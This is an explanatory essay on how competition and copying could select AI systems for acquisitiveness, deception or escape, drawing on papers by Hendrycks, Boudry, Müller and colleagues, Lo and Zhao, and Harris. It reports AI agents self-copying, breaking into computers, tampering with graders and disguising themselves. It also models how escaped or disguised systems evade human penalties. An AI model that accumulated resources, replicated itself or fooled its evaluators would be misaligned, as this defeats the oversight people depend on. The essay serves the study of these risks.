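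## What happens when AI systems compete and are copied?

A capable planner may gather resources because they help it reach its goal. This behavior could also become common among AI systems without this reasoning, as it does among organisms. Companies run thousands of copies of some systems and retire others. If the systems that take or keep more resources also end up with more copies, the disposition spreads, even if training never rewarded it. Whether this happens depends largely on who makes the copies and how they choose what to copy.

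### Competition and domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He called such systems selfish because they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they care about themselves.

Hendrycks's argument starts from Lewontin's three conditions, and the online essay *The Selfish Machine* summarizes how he applies them to AI. Systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from one another. Successive versions, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, form lines of descent. Companies with better systems win customers, and the others fall behind.

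Small advantages can add up under these conditions. Suppose an agent that takes whatever computing power it can reach does 5% more work than one that keeps to its allowance, and each quarter firms copy agents in proportion to the work they did. If the two types start in equal numbers, the first outnumbers the second by about 2.7 to one after five years. But the advantage may disappear if the firms subtract the cost of the extra computing power when they compare agents. Lewontin's conditions establish that some kind of agent will spread, but which kind depends on how the firms account for costs.

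The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made a similar point in a 2025 paper also titled *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that the more intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles Darwinian evolution. Developers and customers can look ahead, and they may want docile, obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication and doubt that even intense market competition would favour selfishness.

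An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, according to an article on the website Human Progress. Breeders put down dogs that attack people, or at least keep them from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely. The article also mentions pit bulls and rottweilers, which people bred for aggression towards other animals. These breeds make the comparison with AI less reassuring, because domestication produces whatever the breeder wants, and an army or a trading firm may want an aggressive or acquisitive AI system.

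Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that highly capable AI systems could pose a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In a 2026 PNAS paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discuss "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

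The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. He also agrees, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that the debate pays too much attention to the arbitrary threshold of human-level intelligence. A virus, for example, can spread without being clever. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely.

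They doubt that people can keep that control. AI systems could evolve much faster than organisms because they can inherit what their predecessors learned and improve by design instead of by chance mutations. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, the three recommend centralized human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". One of their reasons, as TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* summarizes it, is that any imperfect attempt at control will select for traits that help systems escape it.

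Imperfect control can be enough, depending on what people do when they find an unauthorized copy. Suppose each system in a group of 100 makes one such copy a month, and people find 95% of the copies. If they delete only the copies they find, the group grows by 5% a month and reaches nearly 1,900 after five years. If they also delete the system that made each copy, only about ten of the 200 originals and copies remain after a month. Under this stricter rule, the group shrinks as long as people find more than half of the copies. But a variant that evades discovery 60% of the time would grow by 20% a month, so people have to find more than half of the copies of every variant, including the most evasive one.

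Boudry responded to the PNAS paper with a commentary, which he describes in *What Does AI Want?* as a condensed version of his online essay. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the paper had overstated how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) gave several reasons for urgency.

Breeding itself can go wrong, they argue, because people will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare failures. A system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 trials without a fault. Over ten million uses, it would fail about 100 times. Dog breeders face the same problem, but one dog can harm far fewer people than an AI system used that widely.

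Müller and colleagues also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers and installed unauthorized copies. These abilities did not evolve, but they could start an ecosystem scenario. Deception could help a system persuade people to give it access, whether the deception comes from evolution or, as Boudry suggests, from training.

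Finally, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They hold a stronger version, that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome in that range. Someone could share all their factual beliefs and still reject this rule, because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

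### Selection for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) goes further than Boudry and argues that nothing now shaping AI would give it a desire for power. AI systems have no ancestors that competed for food, and they do nothing to maintain themselves. If the electricity failed, a system would stop, and data centre staff would have to restart it.

Users instead select AI for usefulness, which Heylighen considers the opposite of selfishness. He expects this to produce submissive, even sycophantic, systems. He sees this as a separate danger, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can strengthen a person's delusions.

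Buyers generally pay for usefulness, but a useful agent can still accumulate resources. A person who hires an agent to make money will find an acquisitive one useful. So will a firm whose agent finishes jobs faster by using computing power that someone else pays for. A trait can also attract users without serving them well, as sycophancy does.

Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that no physical computer could calculate a complete measure of value for the real world. This objection is weaker, because an agent doesn't need such a measure to see that a second computer would help it finish a calculation. Similarly, the agent in the investment task needed only to compare its capacity with the number of steps left.

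### Twenty agents in a market

In an experiment from October 2026, a simulated market produced systems that a buyer would not want. For *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

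Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid no fines for errors but paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

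Some of the change might come from the rewriting itself, so Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without money. In each round of that condition, rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two other agents, also chosen at random. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
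|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain why the populations diverged. Where agents were fined for errors, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it lost 215 units a round on average. Where agents paid for tokens, a correct answer earned no more than a wrong one. An agent that used 443 tokens a round, as the accurate population did by the end, would have gone bankrupt in the third round, while one that used 160 would have lasted until the seventeenth.

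Charging for tokens reduced quality because the model did its calculations in the text it wrote. The researchers had switched off its separate reasoning mode, so an agent that wrote less also calculated less. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and the correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition. The fall in accuracy was therefore a correlated response, like the extra food that fast-feeding fly larvae needed. The evolved prompts of agents in the market that fined errors had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those of agents that paid for tokens had "Silence is mandatory".

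The neutral results complicate the explanation of the success more than that of the failure. Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67% without selection. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting tended to produce prompts that encouraged fuller working. Part of the rise to 94% in the successful market may have the same cause. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, though its token use was not. In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against any such tendency and overcame it. In eight of the ten runs there, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

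No agent planned to save money, since none knew the payment rule, received feedback or had memory. The agents also did not compete for a shared stock of tokens, so their thrift was not an effort to leave more for others.

A buyer who checked the answers could prevent the collapse. The accurate agents use 283 more tokens than the thrifty ones and are right 84 percentage points more often. If the buyer pays only for correct answers and still charges for tokens, each correct answer must pay more than about 337 tokens cost for the accurate agents to earn more. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and token use.

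The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and it evolved prompts rather than networks. It was also a breeder scenario, since the researchers set the rules and made every copy. They controlled reproduction completely but still got an outcome that no customer would choose, because a rule decided what was copied without anyone inspecting the results.

### Helping people as insurance

Selection can also favour systems that give up some of their own resources to help people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, extend the Brennan–Lo model of choice under shared shocks to AI systems that people can restore after a failure. They consider a lineage of AI instances built from the same network or training recipe. Each instance either helps people, which uses a fraction c of the resources it could have put into making new instances, or puts all its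 resources into copying, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour. The heritable trait is f, the share of instances that help.

If helpful AI lineages make people richer and people respond by running more AI of every kind, lineages that contributed nothing gain just as much. Helpful lineages gain an advantage only if the response favours them in particular.

In the model, that response comes after disasters. Instances that rely on the same network, data and hardware all fail at once with probability p in each generation, which is one cycle of training and use lasting from a few months to a year. After a failure, people restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they tell the two apart.

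The simplest case has perfect accuracy and no other means of recovery. Only the helpful share f survives a failure, and in ordinary generations helping slows the lineage's growth by a factor of 1 − cf. Long-run growth is then highest when

f^p × (1 − cf)^(1−p)

is as large as possible, which happens at f = p/c. If failures strike once in 20 generations and helping takes 10% of an instance's resources, the best share is 0.05/0.10, or one half. The lineage gives up 5% of its growth in ordinary times. A lineage that never helped would grow faster until the first failure and then disappear, like a desert plant whose seeds all germinate in a dry year.

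The general formula includes two things that weaken the incentive. Let h be the number of successors that human restoration gives an instance after a failure, and a the number that the lineage can restore for each instance by its own means. Then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a/h)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the result is negative. The term 1 − s represents people restoring the wrong instances. The term a/h represents the lineage's ability to recover without people.

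With the numbers above and no self-recovery, selection favours helping only if people judge correctly at least 74% of the time. With perfect judgment, selection favours helping only while the lineage's own capacity to recover is below 53% of what people provide. If failures strike once in 50 generations instead, these thresholds tighten to 86% and 20%. Selection for helping is therefore weaker when failures are rare, just as a small hoard brings little benefit where winters are usually mild.

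Rewards in ordinary times can do more. Suppose people give the instances they judge helpful extra resources equal to a fraction B of normal growth. Selection favours helping by every instance if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accurate judgment in place of relatedness. The condition also makes Heylighen's selection for usefulness more precise, since it would work only if customers can recognize real help and pay enough for it.

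The model's most doubtful assumption is that each instance chooses independently, so that a lineage can be half helpful. Copies of one network may behave much more alike. If they all did the same thing in each generation, mixing would bring no benefit. With the original numbers and no self-recovery, selection would then favour a wholly helpful lineage if people judged correctly more than 88% of the time, and a wholly self-directed one otherwise.

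### How the insurance loses its value

Lo and Zhao identify three ways the advantage of helping can disappear. The one closest to resource accumulation is investment in self-recovery. A lineage could spend resources on backups or spare computers instead of helping people, as an animal builds a reserve instead of relying on its neighbours.

Suppose people judge correctly 95% of the time and restore one successor for each instance they choose. Helping then adds nine times as much restoration as it takes away in ordinary growth, since (2 × 0.95 − 1) × 1/0.10 = 9. Selection favours helping and no investment if investment yields less than that, and investment and no helping if it yields more. In both cases, the lineage gives up about 4.5% of its ordinary growth for protection. An improvement in backup technology could therefore end the helping abruptly, even though the lineage would still give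 up about as much growth for protection.

The lineage can also become less dependent on people by growing. People may be able to restore only a limited number of AI systems, so each instance's share of that capacity shrinks as the population grows. Suppose that people can provide 10,000 successors in total after a failure, that their judgment is perfect, and that each instance can restore half a successor by its own means. Selection then stops favouring instances that help once the population passes about 10,500. If the AI population can keep growing without human help, the change is permanent. Otherwise, failures may shrink the population until selection favours helping again. Software repairs may not be limited in this way, because one patch can restore any number of copies.

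The third problem is that people can leave it to others to check which systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the helpful systems that result. People who don't check then do better than those who do, until too few check to sustain any helping by the systems. Checking can spread if checkers receive enough of the benefit themselves, but in most cases only once enough people already check. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, which is slow because one human generation may span 25 to 120 generations of AI. The free-rider problem could arise much sooner among companies deciding whether to pay for audits, though a law could make all of them contribute.

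Even where selection favours some helping, it may favour too little. In the model, helpful AI activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it. Suppose that once AI is everywhere, people need at least a third of its activity to be helpful. With 90% accuracy and a capacity for self-recovery one-tenth of what people provide, selection favours a helpful share of only 26%. If the AI population can also outgrow people without human help, the human population eventually dies out.

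People avoid that outcome if AI systems depend on them completely. When AI systems cannot recover by themselves, a shrinking human population can restore fewer of them, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply and its harmful influence declines before people disappear. Lo and Zhao present all these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has reliable estimates of the quantities involved.

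### When stronger penalties backfire

People can also influence selection directly by refusing to run systems they judge self-directed. Lo and Zhao show that a harsher penalty can make genuine helpfulness less successful. Suppose inspectors misjudge 10% of systems, and a system they judge self-directed loses a fraction of its copies. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, disguising itself as helpful reduces it by 15%, and spreading outside human control reduces it by 20%. In the model, disguised and escaped systems avoid the penalty completely, while helpful systems that inspectors misjudge still lose copies.

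| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Disguised | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The figures are growth relative to a system that gives up no resources and suffers no penalty. Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that range, the inspectors' mistakes slow helpful systems so much that disguised systems grow faster. Better inspection would widen the range, as would making disguise or escape require more resources.

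AI agents have already shown something like disguise. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents can find these strategies, but not that selection among copies had favoured them.

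Even successful control may have little lasting effect once it ends. If people then restore helpful and self-directed systems equally often, and helping reduces an instance's growth by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its earlier value over 50 AI generations.

### Systems that design their successors

Lo and Zhao take the available types as given and ask which will spread. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies systems that create new types by designing their own successors. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore represents evolution as a branching tree of programs in which no lineage returns to an earlier program. Each program determines the probabilities of its possible successors, and its fitness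 is the amount of computing power that people allocate to it.

Average fitness need not increase in this model. If every program designs one successor, and each is slightly worse than its parent, people have nothing better to choose. A program with higher fitness can also have a lineage that grows less in the long run. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its later descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first lineage has 3 units of computing power and the second has 1,024. A lineage's long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, over generations, of its average fitness.

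Harris's main theorem gives conditions under which fitness does rise. The fitness that programs can reach must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest reachable value, and almost all running programs end up close to it.

Locking works because it preserves good designs. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 usually designs useless successors but makes a locked copy 1% of the time. A rival lineage has a constant fitness of 1.5. The locked copies start far behind, but their number relative to the rival's grows by a third each generation, so they overtake it after 17 generations. Harris also proves that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so most systems running at that point no longer redesign themselves.

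High fitness in AI systems is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers systems whose fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. If the two traits evolve independently and the conditions of the main theorem hold, both approach their highest reachable values. The proof doesn't depend on the second trait being deception, so it would apply equally to skill at earning money if people gave more computing power to systems that earned more.

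Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for fooling evaluators, but systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. The main theorem also does not rule out catastrophe, because even a tiny share of bad programs can matter if one is enough to cause it. The model assumes that programs do not communicate, combine their code or change their designs in response to what people do, all of which could happen in practice.

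### Which disputes depend on who controls copying?

Boudry and Müller's group both expect uncontrolled reproduction to be dangerous, and they disagree mostly about how near it is. The self-copying experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but a lasting population would also need computers to run on, a way to pay for them or to hide, and on average more than one surviving copy from each system. Evidence that unauthorized copies persisted and multiplied outside a test would count heavily against Boudry's view, while it would gain support if people kept finding and deleting such copies quickly even as systems became more capable.

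Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to look for the danger before a population exists. They would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in those instances, and whether it can alter them. They would also check whether something such as market performance selects among the results, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as cloud servers. They want developers to keep records of descent and to block systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. The records would help determine whether a breeder controls a given population.

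Other disputes would remain even if people made every copy. Pilgrim and colleagues had full control, and accuracy still collapsed because their rule did not reward it. Harris's result about deception also assumes that people allocate all the computing power. Both outcomes depend on what the people in charge can measure and choose to reward. Facts about copying also can't settle how much precaution a small chance of disaster justifies.

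Control over copying affects resource accumulation more directly. Suppose an agent earns $330 a month and its computing power costs $300. If its owner collects the $30 and decides how many copies to run, an agent that holds on to money has no advantage. The owner may run more copies of agents that earn well, but that favours earning for the owner. If the agent can instead spend the surplus on running more copies of itself, its numbers grow by 10% a month and double about every seven months. An otherwise identical agent that spends the $30 on something else does not multiply. Selection then favours agents that keep what they earn until they can turn it into copies. An owner could create this situation just by letting agents pay their own bills.
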